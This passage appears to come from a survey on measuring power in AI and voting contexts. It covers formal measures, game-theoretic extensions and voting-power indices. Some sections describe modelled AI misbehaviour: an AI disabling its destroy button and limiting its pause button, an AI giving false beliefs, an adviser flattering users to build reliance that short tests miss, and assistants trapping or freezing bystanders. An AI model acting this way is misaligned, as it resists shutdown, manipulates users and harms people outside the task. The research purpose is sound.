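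The protection for the weakest can be very strong. If two people each have 1 bit of power, equivalent to one yes-or-no choice, then with ξ at 1, no increase in one person's power can make up for the other losing their only choice. But with three such people, raising two of them above 2 bits each can outweigh the third person's loss. With ξ at 2, even unlimited gains for three people cannot make up for a fourth losing their only bit.

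P is not directly comparable between groups of different sizes. One person with 3 bits gives P = 3, two such people give P = 2, and eight give P = 0, although each person has the same power in all three cases. With ξ at 1, adding log₂ of the number of people corrects for this. The 5-and-1 group then scores 0.91 + 1 = 1.91, the same as two people with 1.91 bits each. Analysts should also publish the individual figures, because readers may want a different trade-off between equality and total power.

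### Side effects of maximizing human power

Heitzig and Potham intend their measure as an objective for AI systems, so they extend it over time and uncertain futures in a way that favours steady and predictable power. The AI would choose higher-scoring actions more often but would not always take the top-scoring one, because the measure almost certainly misses some important aspects of power. They worked out some of the AI's likely behaviour in small mathematical models.

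Some of the effects are desirable. In one model, a person wants the AI to do either A or B and makes a mistake at 10% of steps. If γ is 0.99 and the AI obeys immediately, the person's capability for each goal is 0.89. If the AI asks for confirmation once, capability rises to 0.96. Asking again would lower it slightly, so the AI asks only once. The AI would also make binding promises about its own behaviour so that people can plan, and would avoid overwhelming them with options.

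The way the AI treats its own controls is more worrying. In one of the simulations, a person has 100 bits of power while the AI is running and 90 while it is paused. The AI disables the destroy button if the chance that the person will destroy it is not negligible. It leaves the pause button working only if the person is likely to press it on fewer than about one step in eleven, because frequent pausing reduces the person's power as the AI calculates it.

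Heitzig and Potham also list possible effects that they did not analyse formally:

- The AI might gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.
- It might give people false beliefs about each other if those beliefs helped them to cooperate.
- It might refuse to give someone a tool that they would probably use to harm themselves or others.
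- It might take power from some people to give it to others.

Suggested partial remedies include making the AI plan for the possibility that it stops working, so that people do not come to depend on it too much. Despite these effects, the formula can still be used for measurement, because an auditor can calculate how much power people have without giving any AI system a reason to raise the score.

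### Choosing a measure

The heating controls show where the measures agree. The table gives POWER for independent random rewards, and Heitzig and Potham's measure for the goals "warm" and "cold" without discounting.

| Control | Possible chance of warmth | POWER | Heitzig and Potham, ζ = 1 (bits) | Heitzig and Potham, ζ = 2 (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead dial, room warm half the time | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
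| Dead dial, room warm 90% of the time | 90% | 0.50 | 0 | −0.29 | 0 |
| Live dial | 20% to 90% | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Switch that misfires 10% of the time | 10% to 90% | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Perfect switch | 0% to 100% | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

From the live dial down, each range contains the ones above it, and every measure gives the same order. The two dead dials are the only pair that can't be ranked by their ranges. An exponent of 2 gives them different scores because one room is more predictable. With that exponent, a score of zero therefore doesn't mean that a control has no effect. To find the effect, an analyst has to compare the score with what it would be if the control were disconnected.

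A measurer comparing two positions should first check whether one's possible futures include all of the other's. If they do, the position with more futures has at least as much power for any goal, so the measurer doesn't need a distribution of goals to compare them. The main exception is a person who can be confused by extra options, as with the menu of 100.

If the ranges overlap, the choice of measure depends on what the measurer knows. When the agent has one known goal, its chance of achieving that goal is more informative than an average over many goals. POWER suits a safety evaluator who wants to know what an AI system could do with the best possible policy. Heitzig and Potham's measure is better for people using a real product, if someone has tested the model of their behaviour. Empowerment is useful when nobody can write a credible list of goals, but the analyst should check whether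 a high score comes from differences that matter to anyone.

Analysts should run whichever goal-based measure they choose at least twice, once with goals that most outcomes satisfy and once with goals that only a few do. If Vera scores higher in one run and Sam in the other, they should report both results.

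## Measuring power when other agents respond

An agent's POWER or empowerment is easiest to calculate when its surroundings follow fixed rules, but other people and programs react to what the agent does. In the approve-and-request office, the manager's effect on the heat was 1, 0.6 or 0, depending on how often the scheduling program requested it. If the program learns from the manager's behaviour, that effect could change after the measurement. Anyone measuring power therefore has to make assumptions about the other agents, and these can affect the result more than the choice of formula.

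### Three assumptions about the other agents

Suppose two offices share a boiler that can supply a total of ten hours of heat a day. Ines manages one office and Omar the other, and each sets a valve to "modest" or "high". If both choose high, the boiler cuts out and neither office gets any heat. Each cell of the table gives Ines's hours of heat, then Omar's.

| | Omar: modest | Omar: high |
|---|---|---|
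| Ines: modest | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| Ines: high | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

If Omar keeps to his present strategy of setting his valve to modest, Ines can get 7 hours of warmth by choosing high. An analyst can work this out from records of what Omar does, but the answer no longer holds if he changes his strategy. If he also chooses high that day, they both get nothing.

Omar might instead respond in his own interest. Game theorists usually look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. This table has three equilibria. In the first, Ines chooses high and Omar chooses modest, which gives her 7 hours. In the second, they swap choices and she gets 3. In the third, each chooses modest at random on 60% of days. Ines then averages 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2 hours from modest and 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 from high, so she has no reason to change. Assuming self-interest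 alone doesn't determine which of the three figures is right.

If Omar tries to leave Ines with as few hours as possible, he always chooses high, and the best Ines can do is choose modest and get 3 hours. We can calculate this amount without knowing Omar's goals, and it is the only amount Ines can count on.

These assumptions can even disagree about whether a change gives Ines more power. Suppose she sets her valve to high and removes the handle. If Omar sees this and looks after himself, he will choose modest, because 3 hours are better than none, and Ines gets 7. If he does his worst, she gets nothing. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, decline to measure an agent's capabilities by counting its strategies partly for this reason, since an agent can force an opponent to back down by giving up some of its own options. They hold the other players' strategies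 fixed and look at how close the agent comes to its best response:

capability = (reward obtained − lowest available reward) / (highest available reward − lowest available reward)

When Omar chooses modest, Ines can get 5 or 7 hours. If she tosses a coin each morning, she averages 6, so her capability is (6 − 5)/(7 − 5) = 0.5. If she always chooses modest, her capability is 0, even though she could get 7 hours. Capability measures skill, so a low score does not mean a lack of opportunity.

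### POWER in games

Turner and Jacob Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended POWER by assuming that everyone else keeps their present strategy:

POWER of player i = average over i's possible goals of [the highest expected reward i can get, given the other players' strategies]

The expected reward averages over the other players' possible goals and any random choices they make. Turner first considered assuming that the other players would do their worst, whatever the player's goal, but dropped the idea. Turner concluded that in a game played once, the other players' strategies make up an agent's situation, much as the current state does for an agent acting alone.

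The main result is about *constant-sum games*, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total. In such a game, the players' POWERs add up to at least that total, and their sum equals it only at a Nash equilibrium. For example, suppose the landlord installs a boiler that never cuts out. If both managers choose high, they now get 5 hours each, so the rewards in every cell of the table add up to 10.

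| Present strategies | Ines's POWER | Omar's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both modest | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Ines modest, Omar high | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Both high (equilibrium) | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The result follows because a player's best response earns at least as much as the player's actual strategy. Adding this up over all players, total POWER is at least the total actual reward, which is the constant. The two are equal only if everyone is already playing a best response for every goal they might have. When both managers choose modest, each could gain 2 hours at the other's expense, and total POWER counts both gains even though the managers can't both get them.

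Stavrianos gives the example of two beginners at chess. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the constant is 0. Either beginner could win easily by playing perfectly against the other's mistakes, so each has a POWER close to 1 and the total is close to 2. As both improve, the total falls towards 0. A player who improves doesn't change their own POWER but lowers their opponent's, even if the opponent plays exactly as before.

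One reader commented that the theorem was obvious, since playing well in a constant-sum game leaves less for everyone else. Turner had not found it obvious, because he expected the POWERs to add up to the constant whatever strategies the players used. The same reader raised a more serious difficulty, that an analyst now has to find out what strategies the other players are using. Turner also added a warning to a later copy of Stavrianos's post that it is a mistake to treat the reward function used to train an AI system as the system's goal. This matters more for predicting what a trained system will try to do than for measuring what it could achieve.

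### Human and AI agents in a maze

Some early evidence on POWER between people and AI systems comes from simulations that Edouard Harris, a co-founder of the company Gladstone AI, published in October 2022. They rest on the assumption that a powerful AI learns so much faster than people do that, from its point of view, people stand still. The procedure has three steps:

1. The "human" agent learns the best policy for each of many random goals, while the AI moves at random.
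2. The human stops learning. The AI then learns its own best policy against each of the human's policies.
3. The analyst calculates how well each agent does from every combination of positions, averaged over the goals.

The order of learning makes a big difference, as the original boiler table shows. Suppose Ines learns first, while Omar sets his valve by tossing a coin. The modest setting gives her 4 hours on average and the high setting gives her 3.5, so she settles on modest. Omar then learns that his best reply is high, and he gets 7 hours while she gets 3. If Omar learned first, Ines would get the 7 hours.

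Harris placed the two agents in a maze of 31 cells and gave them unrelated goals. The human had the most POWER when it stood at a junction and the AI stood at a dead end. The AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was. Across all 961 combinations of positions, the two agents' POWERs were negatively correlated, so combinations that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. In a smaller simulation on a nine-cell grid, this correlation was about −0.5 and rose to zero only when the correlation between the agents' goals reached about 0.2.

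At first the agents could share a cell. When Harris ruled this out, agents that cared mostly about the next step became less opposed, because both had fewer options side by side and so did better apart. Far-sighted agents became more opposed, and the AI had its highest POWER when it was close enough to trap the human in a dead-end corridor.

Harris describes these results as anecdotal examples, not a systematic study, and two features of the design make conflict more likely. First, each random goal assigned a value to every *pair* of positions, so each agent cared where the other one stood. If each had cared only about its own cell, and they could share cells, neither agent's position would have affected the other's POWER and the correlation would have been zero. The AI would also have gained little from trapping the human in a corridor. Second, the human never adapts to the AI, so the human's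 POWER reflects how well its old behavior works in a changed environment, while the AI's POWER reflects the best it could do.

### One agent's power over another

A player's POWER is about what that player can achieve. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure what one agent could do to another. They define the *one-step adversarial power* of agent j over agent i as

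power of j over i = i's expected reward if everyone follows their present policy − i's expected reward if j takes the action that is worst for i, for one step only

With the original boiler and both valves on modest, Omar's power over Ines is 5 − 3 = 2 hours. Ines gets the most hours, 7, by moving to high, but Omar could then cut her to zero. His power over her therefore rises to 7 hours, which is also its highest value. Li and Dennis compare this trade-off with an assembly line, which produces more than people working separately but stops if any one worker stops.

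They use the measure to train cooperating agents that accept a slightly lower reward in return for less exposure. In one of their small games, a player can earn either 3 points, all of which the other player could take away, or 2 points that are safe. If we subtract λ for each point of exposure, the risky option is worth 3 − 3λ and the safe one 2, so the player should choose the safe option when λ is above 1/3.

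By this definition, an agent can affect another with everything it does and still have no power over it. Suppose player 1 has three possible actions, and each takes ten points from player 2. The measure gives 0 because player 1's choice makes no difference. Li and Dennis regard the harm as inevitable, which is reasonable if the question is what player 1 can do with the choices available. But that view depends on a baseline that includes player 1. A landlord deciding whether to accept a new tenant would want to compare the building with and without that tenant, and a tenant who harms the neighbours by any available action would then matter a great deal.

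Under this definition, an agent already doing its worst always scores zero, so the measure detects threats but not harm already under way. If Ines chooses modest and Omar already chooses high, she gets 3 hours, which is the least he can leave her. His power over her is 3 − 3 = 0, even though she would get 5 hours if he relented. The measure can also miss an agent that does little damage in one step but a lot over a hundred.

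### An adviser whose influence grows

An adviser that only sends messages changes the world when somebody acts on them. Oberman, whose four conditions for a measure of power appeared earlier, models this as a mixture:

next state is drawn from (1 − ε) × T₀ + ε × D

The number ε is the person's *reliance*, the fraction of their behaviour that follows the advice. T₀ gives the probability of each next state if the person does what they would have done anyway, and D gives the probabilities if they do what the message directs. Suppose a driver would take the coast road on 80% of trips without advice, and a navigation assistant always recommends the motorway. With a reliance of 0.25, the driver takes the coast road on 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 0% = 60% of trips.

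Reliance changes as the conversation goes on:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Growth slows as ε rises, because the person has less independence left to lose. If reliance starts at zero, never fades and grows each round by 1% of the remaining independence, it is 1 − 0.99ᵗ after t rounds, or about 0.39 after 50. If it also fades by 1% per round, it reaches about 0.32 after 50 rounds and never passes 0.5.

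Oberman measures the person's power by their *guaranteed value*:

guaranteed value = the most the person can secure with any policy of their own, if the adviser sends the messages that are worst for them

The adviser's power is the largest *deviation* it could cause from the person's default behaviour. To calculate it, the analyst compares the share of the person's time that each set of situations and actions would take up with and without the advice, and takes the largest difference. Time further in the future counts for less. Both measures hold reliance at its current level.

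In the simplest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 and an easy task worth 0. Without an adviser, they always choose the hard task. The worst adviser always recommends the easy one.

| | At the start | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 0 | 0.39 |
| Guaranteed value per round | 1 | 0.61 |
| Adviser's largest deviation | 0 | 0.39 |

An evaluator who tested this adviser on its first day would correctly find that it had no power, but that finding would be badly wrong 50 rounds later. Inspecting each message for harmful advice wouldn't solve the problem, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway. The conversation itself changes the adviser's power, so the evaluator has to measure it again.

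The length of the relationship also affects whether the adviser has any reason to build reliance. Suppose its reward each round is the user's approval, and a user who relies on it completely gives 1 point more than one who doesn't rely on it at all. A flattering message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it lowers approval by 0.1 points in that round. If it raises reliance from 0 to 0.01, it adds 0.01 points in every later round. The adviser discounts each later round by a factor of 0.95, and reliance returns to zero at the end of the session.

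- In a 15-round session, flattery in the first round brings a return in 14 later rounds, worth 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) = 0.097 points. This is less than the cost of 0.1.
- In a 16-round session there is one more round of return, and the total is 0.102 points. This is slightly more than the cost.

The policy that maximizes approval therefore never flatters in 15-round sessions and flatters only in the first round of 16-round sessions. That one round raises reliance to just 0.01. But if the relationship never ends and reliance doesn't fade, Oberman's formula gives 64 consecutive rounds of flattery, which raise reliance to about 0.47. Someone who tested the adviser only in 15-round sessions would not see any flattery.

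These results describe a model, not any particular product. Nobody has estimated the growth rate or the approval bonus for a real assistant here, and Oberman calls the equation for reliance "deliberately a caricature". A single measure of reliance also can't describe somebody who follows an assistant's directions without question but ignores its medical advice.

### What worst-case measures overstate

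Guaranteed value is often much lower than what a person actually gets, as when an adviser always recommends what the person would have done anyway. Oberman defends reporting the lower number by citing the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that a person is unfree if somebody else can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that interference never happens. This is a good reason to report the loss of control, but it doesn't justify predicting that somebody with a reliance of 0.39 will lose 39% of what they value.

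The calculation can also make people look more helpless than they are, because it assumes that a person who doesn't follow the advice learns nothing from it. A driver told to leave the motorway might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a different detour. Oberman shows that people who can use messages in this way can guarantee at least as much as people who can't, so the model may overstate their loss.

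Worst-case bounds can be too loose to be useful. Oberman proves that the total value a person can no longer guarantee is at most ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is reliance and γ is the discount factor. With ε at 0.39 and γ at 0.95, this bound is more than 150, but earning the maximum of 1 in every round would give a discounted total of only 20. The loss of guaranteed value in the two-task example is about 8. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1 − γ, which is 0.05 in this case.

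The adviser's deviation has a different weakness, because it doesn't measure how much a change matters. An assistant that can move 39% of a driver's trips to a parallel street has the same score as one that can send 39% of them into a river.

Finally, an agent may harm itself by doing its worst to another. If Ines chooses high, Omar can deny her heat only by cutting off his own. Assuming the worst case is sensible for an adversary with nothing to lose, but Omar needs to keep his own office warm. An analyst could report the 3 hours Ines can guarantee alongside the 7 she can get under Omar's present strategy. The 4-hour difference depends on Omar's restraint.

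### Helping one person at another's expense

Other people can also lose power when nobody is trying to take it from them. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) simulates an assistant that helps one person, the user, while another, the bystander, moves around the same small grid. Both people want to reach a star, and they can stand on it together, so they have no reason to compete. The assistant isn't given either person's goal. It learns to increase the user's empowerment, which it estimates by assuming the user moves at random.

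In the first layout, the user starts in a corner behind a box. The assistant pushes the box into a hallway, which frees the user but traps the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside, and it could later have pulled the box back, but its objective did not reward it for doing so. The bystander had less empowerment and less reward than with an assistant that acted at random.

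Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with three other objectives, including the number of places the user could reach. When the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much. In another version, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps at a time. It learned to do this more and more often, only because freezing the bystander increased the user's empowerment.

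They then moved the key and the goal to make 110 variations of the first layout. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the walls, boxes and starting positions stayed the same and the assistant couldn't see the goals, so it had little reason to behave differently. Yang and colleagues designed the layouts by hand and note that the effect requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time. The experiments show that this kind of harm can happen even when people's goals don't conflict, but we can't infer from them how often it would happen in a hospital or a home.

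An assistant that maximized the sum of both people's empowerment was much better for the bystander, whose empowerment it increased in 52% of the 106 layouts and did not significantly change in the rest. However, the user reached the goal less often. A plain sum can also hide one person's loss when another person gains, so Heitzig and Potham prefer a total that gives extra weight to the least powerful. Whichever total an evaluator uses, the evaluation has to include people the assistant was never supposed to serve, because a study that measured only the user's empowerment would have counted the blocked hallway as a success.

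### Is power zero-sum?

In a constant-sum game at equilibrium, one player's POWER can rise only if somebody else's falls, but most situations are not like this. With the original boiler, each manager has a POWER of 7 when both are on modest. If both move to high, each manager's POWER falls to 3, because the best either can do alone is to go back to modest. Yang and colleagues' user, by contrast, could have gained power without the bystander losing any.

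Games in which everyone receives the same reward are the opposite extreme from constant-sum games. Stavrianos suspects that total POWER in such a game is as high as possible, and a follow-up, *Game Theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, treats the two kinds of game as ends of a range, with POWER becoming scarcer as the players' goals diverge. But shared goals may not be enough to make POWER high. Suppose two friends want to meet, and meeting is worth 10 to each of them at one café but only 1 at another. If each expects the other at the worse café, neither can do better by going elsewhere alone, so each has a POWER of 1.

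The sum of people's separate capacities can also exceed what they can achieve together. In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a seafront road. A car alone on the motorway gets 6 points and a car alone on the seafront gets 2, but if both take the motorway, congestion reduces their scores to 3 each. Each car could get 6, but the two can average at most 4. Likewise, the POWERs of the two managers on modest add up to 14 hours, but the boiler can supply only 10.

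The measure itself can also make power zero-sum. If a voting index always divides a total of 1 among the voters, one voter's score can rise only if another's falls, even when a change in the rules has made it easier for all of them to get what they want.

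## Measuring power in votes and other joint decisions

When a fixed rule turns several voters' choices into one decision, the state has only two values, "passed" and "failed", and someone measuring power can list every possible combination of votes. Shareholder meetings and committees work like this, and so does a group of AI agents when a program polls them and takes the majority answer.

### Who is pivotal

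Suppose Ana holds 50 of a company's 100 shares, Ben holds 49 and Cleo holds 1, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. Ana can pass it with either of the others, but Ben and Cleo can't pass it without her because they have only 50 votes between them. A voter is *pivotal* if changing that voter's vote alone would change the outcome.

| Ana | Ben | Cleo | Outcome | Pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | passes | Ana |
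| yes | yes | no | passes | Ana, Ben |
| yes | no | yes | passes | Ana, Cleo |
| yes | no | no | fails | Ben, Cleo |
| no | yes | yes | fails | Ana |
| no | yes | no | fails | Ana |
| no | no | yes | fails | Ana |
| no | no | no | fails | nobody |

The *Penrose–Banzhaf measure*, named after Lionel Penrose and John Banzhaf, is the fraction of these combinations in which a voter is pivotal. The absolute measure is 6/8 = 3/4 for Ana and 2/8 = 1/4 each for Ben and Cleo. Dividing these values by their total of 5/4 gives the normalized values, which are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

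The *Shapley–Shubik index* considers the orders in which voters can join the yes side, instead of combinations of voters. The shareholders join one at a time, and whoever brings the total to at least 51 gets the credit. Ana gets it in the four orders where she joins second or third. Ben gets it only in the order Ana, Ben, Cleo, and Cleo only in the order Ana, Cleo, Ben. There are six orders, so the index is 2/3 for Ana and 1/6 for each of the others. This is the Shapley value applied to votes, and the same averaging over orders can divide credit among the steps of an AI agent's run.

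By all these measures, Ben's 49 shares give him no more power over the vote than Cleo's single share gives her. Arash Abizadeh's *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?* describes a starker case, in which three parties on a council hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the votes and a majority decides. The party with 60% is always the only pivotal one.

Normalized values can mislead when the voting rule changes. If the company required all 100 votes, each shareholder would be pivotal only when the other two voted yes, so all three would have an absolute value of 1/4. Ana's power would fall and the other two shareholders would be pivotal exactly as often as before, but Ben's normalized value would rise from 1/5 to 1/3. Felsenthal and Machover (2005), in *Voting Power*, attribute such confusion to treating influence as a share of a fixed payoff.

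### What each measure assumes about the votes

The absolute Penrose–Banzhaf value is the probability that a voter is pivotal if everyone votes by tossing a fair coin. The Shapley–Shubik index is the same probability under a different assumption. Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, describe this assumption as a model of voters who judge proposals by a common standard. Each proposal has the same probability p of winning each voter's support, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

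Ana is pivotal unless Ben and Cleo both vote no, so her probability of being pivotal is 1 − (1 − p)². Averaged over all values of p, this is 2/3. Ben is pivotal when Ana votes yes and Cleo votes no, which has probability p(1 − p) and averages 1/6. The coin-tossing model fixes p at 1/2, which gives 3/4 for Ana and 1/4 for Ben.

Assuming that each voter decides by tossing a coin can be a sensible way to judge a voting rule before knowing who will use it, even though it describes real voters poorly. The assumption becomes a problem when someone reports the result as the power of particular voters whose habits are known.

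### Copies of one model

Suppose five AI agents decide by majority whether to approve payments. Three are copies of one model and always vote the same way. The other two are different models that vote independently, and each of the five agents approves half of the requests. An analyst who treats all five as independent finds that each is pivotal in 6 of 16 cases, when the other four split evenly.

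| | Assuming independence | With three identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Each of the other two agents | 0.375 | 0 |
| Whoever controls the shared model | not counted | 1 |

The other two agents never change the outcome, because the three copies are a majority. One copy is pivotal only when the other two agents both vote against it. But anyone who can change the copies' shared instructions can decide every payment.

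This last figure comes from intervening on the model, and the 0.25 comes from intervening on one copy's vote. A single copy doesn't have the power of all three just because they always agree. Similarly, Ingham and Kolodny point out that two newspapers may always report the same scandals, but if one kept quiet about a scandal, the other would still print it.

Copies of the same model sometimes disagree because its answers vary from one run to the next. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that their votes are still correlated, since some questions are harder for the model than others. Adding copies mostly makes the group settle on the model's most common answer.

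Using models from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

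Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between the judges' errors)

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. The panel included models as old as GPT-4o, but the problem persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), a majority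 vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%.

Effective votes measure how much a panel adds to accuracy, not who has power in it. Nine perfect judges would always agree, so none would ever be pivotal, but the panel would always be right. Agreement harms accuracy only when judges share errors, but it makes each judge less likely to be pivotal whether the others are right or wrong.

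### Following a vote through a causal network

Simply replacing coin tosses with the observed pattern of votes doesn't fix the measure. Machover (2007), in *Discussion topic*, describes five voters who use majority rule and always split 5–0 or 4–1. Nobody is ever pivotal, so everyone's power would be zero, which Machover calls absurd. Counting how often each voter gets the result they voted for doesn't work either, because it would give a perfect score to Dahl's "chameleon" senator, who predicts which side will win and votes with it.

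What these calculations leave out is why the votes agree. Bovens and Beisbart (2008), in *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters*, therefore start from a causal network, a diagram with an arrow from each vote to anything it influences. They switch one person's vote, let the votes it influences respond, and keep everything else as it was:

D = P(voter says no) × [chance of passing if the vote switches to yes − chance of passing as things stand] + P(voter says yes) × [chance of passing as things stand − chance of passing if the vote switches to no]

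In one of their examples, three people vote by majority, and each votes yes half the time. The second person sees the first person's vote and copies it 90% of the time. The third votes independently.

- If the first person votes no, the proposal passes only if both of the others say yes, which has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If that vote switches to yes, the second person usually follows, and the proposal passes with probability 0.95. D is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.
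- If the second person votes no, the first probably did too, and the chance of passing is again 0.05. Switching the second vote leaves the first one alone, so the chance of passing rises only to 0.55. D is 0.5.
- The third person matters only when the others disagree, so D is 0.1.

Suppose instead that the first two people agree just as often because they share political views, and neither influences the other. The voting record would be the same, but D would be 0.5 for each of them and still 0.1 for the third. So we can't determine how much power the first person has from voting records alone. Bovens and Beisbart suggest looking at who votes first, or changing one person's vote to see whether another follows. The second test is hard to arrange in a court but easy with AI agents, because a tester can replace one agent's answer and rerun the others.

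The measure also gives a more sensible answer for Machover's five voters. If each voter is influenced by everyone who voted earlier, D is 2/3 for the first voter, then 1/2, 1/3, about 1/4, and 0 for the last. The fourth value is the least certain and could be anywhere from 0 to 1/3, because the pattern of votes leaves some of the necessary probabilities undefined. When votes are independent and evenly split, D equals the absolute Penrose–Banzhaf value.

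D can be negative. If two people always vote the opposite way from a third whom they dislike, the third person's D is −1, because that person's vote always causes the opposite outcome. *How to make a difference* (Beisbart and Bovens, 2009) proposes a later version that counts the probability that the outcome changes in either direction, so it never falls below zero.

Some voting theorists would object that D combines the power of a vote with the power to persuade. Bovens and Beisbart reply that people normally mean this combination when they talk about political influence. Someone designing a voting system still needs to know the two separately, because they call for different remedies. For example, hiding the first person's vote from the second would reduce the first person's D from 0.9 to 0.5 without changing the voting rule, provided the second person then voted independently.

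### The unanimous vote

Suppose three committee members with equal votes approve a payment 3–0 by majority rule. No member was pivotal, because the payment would still have passed 2–1 if any one of them had voted no. If exercised influence is the change from that baseline, each member's influence is zero, even though their votes together approved the payment.

Lawyers use the NESS test for cases like this. An action contributed to an outcome if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, meaning that some set of things that actually happened was enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without that action. *Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) gives the example of three walkers who lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two could have managed it. Any two walkers are a sufficient set, and each walker is necessary to both pairs that include them,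 so all three contributed. The same reasoning applies to the three committee members.

The set must contain only things that happened. In an example from *A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2008), a poisoner serves a man deadly mushrooms and intends to poison his wine too, but fails. Drinking the wine didn't contribute to his death, even though it would have killed him if she had poisoned it.

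The test itself gives only a yes or a no. To get a degree, Braham and van Hees count the sufficient sets in which each action is necessary, then divide by the total for everyone:

degree of causation = sets in which this action is necessary / sum of the same count over all actions

The usual legal version of the test considers only *minimal* sets, in which every element is necessary. Braham and van Hees reject this for measurement because it can give the smallest share to a member who could have passed the proposal alone. Suppose all five members vote for a proposal that passes if member 1 or at least three of the other four support it. Member 1 belongs to only one minimal set, which contains nobody else, while each of the others belongs to three, so member 1's share would be 1/13 and everyone else's 3/13. If a set can also contain unnecessary votes, member 1 is necessary in 11 sets and each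 of the others in 3, so the shares are 11/23 and 3/23.

An agent can have a positive share of the causation without having power over the outcome. Suppose one firm dumps 2 litres of a toxin into a river, another dumps half a litre, and 1 litre is enough to kill the fish. Braham and van Hees treat each half-litre as a separate action and give the second firm a fifth of the causation. But that firm could not have killed the fish alone, and could not have saved them by dumping nothing.

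### Shares or absolute amounts

Felsenthal and Machover accept the test but object to turning the counts into shares. If the committee required unanimity, each member could have stopped the payment and so would have contributed more than under majority rule, yet each member's share would be 1/3 under both rules.

Their second objection involves a takeover. Seven shareholders with 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes unanimously pass a proposal that needs 11. The largest shareholder's degree of causation is 11/23, or 47.8%. If that shareholder first buys one of the single votes and casts all 7 in favour, the figure drops to 17/36, or 47.2%, even though the shareholder casts more votes for the proposal.

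Braham and van Hees's method for the toxin would avoid this problem. If each of the 16 votes counts as a separate action, the share rises from 6/16 to 7/16 after the purchase. But everyone's share is then proportional to their votes, so Ben would get 49% of the credit for a unanimous yes and Cleo 1%, although either could have replaced the other. The method works for litres of toxin because a firm can pour any amount, but it is much less convincing for a block of shares that always votes together.

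Felsenthal and Machover's own measure is the fraction of sufficient sets in which a voter is necessary, where a sufficient set is any group of actual yes-voters that would have been enough to pass the proposal. If three equal members all vote yes under majority rule, there are four such sets, the three pairs and the full committee. Each member is necessary in two of them, so each scores 1/2. Under unanimity, each scores 1. Felsenthal and Machover would still use shares to divide a fixed fine or reward, but only after calculating the absolute amounts.

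### Credit for partial efficacy

Abizadeh and Vetta make a broader criticism. If members of a 3–0 majority help to cause the result, then a measure of power that counts only pivotal votes is leaving something out. Their *recursive measure* gives each voter a score for every possible combination of votes:

- 1 if the voter is pivotal.
- 0 if the voter is on the losing side.
- Otherwise, the average of the voter's scores in all the combinations where one winning vote has switched but the outcome is the same.

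In the 3–0 vote, switching one yes to no gives three possible 2–1 votes. Each member is pivotal in two of them and on the losing side in the third, so each scores (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3. With larger majorities, the calculation repeats until it reaches combinations of votes in which somebody is pivotal. A voter's power is the average score over all combinations, weighted by their probabilities.

The table compares the results for three unanimous votes. In the last one, Ana, Ben and Cleo all vote no, and the scores measure their contributions to blocking the proposal.

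| Measure | Majority rule, 3–0 | Unanimity rule, 3–0 | Ana, Ben and Cleo all vote no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal or not | 0 each | 1 each | 0, 0, 0 |
| Braham and van Hees | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| Felsenthal and Machover | 1/2 each | 1 each | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| Recursive measure | 2/3 each | 1 each | 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

If all combinations are equally likely, partial credit raises each member's power under majority rule with equal votes from 1/2 to 2/3. Ana's power rises from 3/4 to 5/6. Ben's and Cleo's both rise from 1/4 to 17/48, or about 0.35, so Ben's other 48 shares still give him no extra power.

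One could reply that the group caused the unanimous result and no individual did, but Abizadeh and Vetta find it implausible that a group could cause something when none of its members played any part. That is a good reason to give the members some credit for what happened, but a weaker reason to add the credit to a measure of what each of them *could* do, since no member could have stopped the payment alone.

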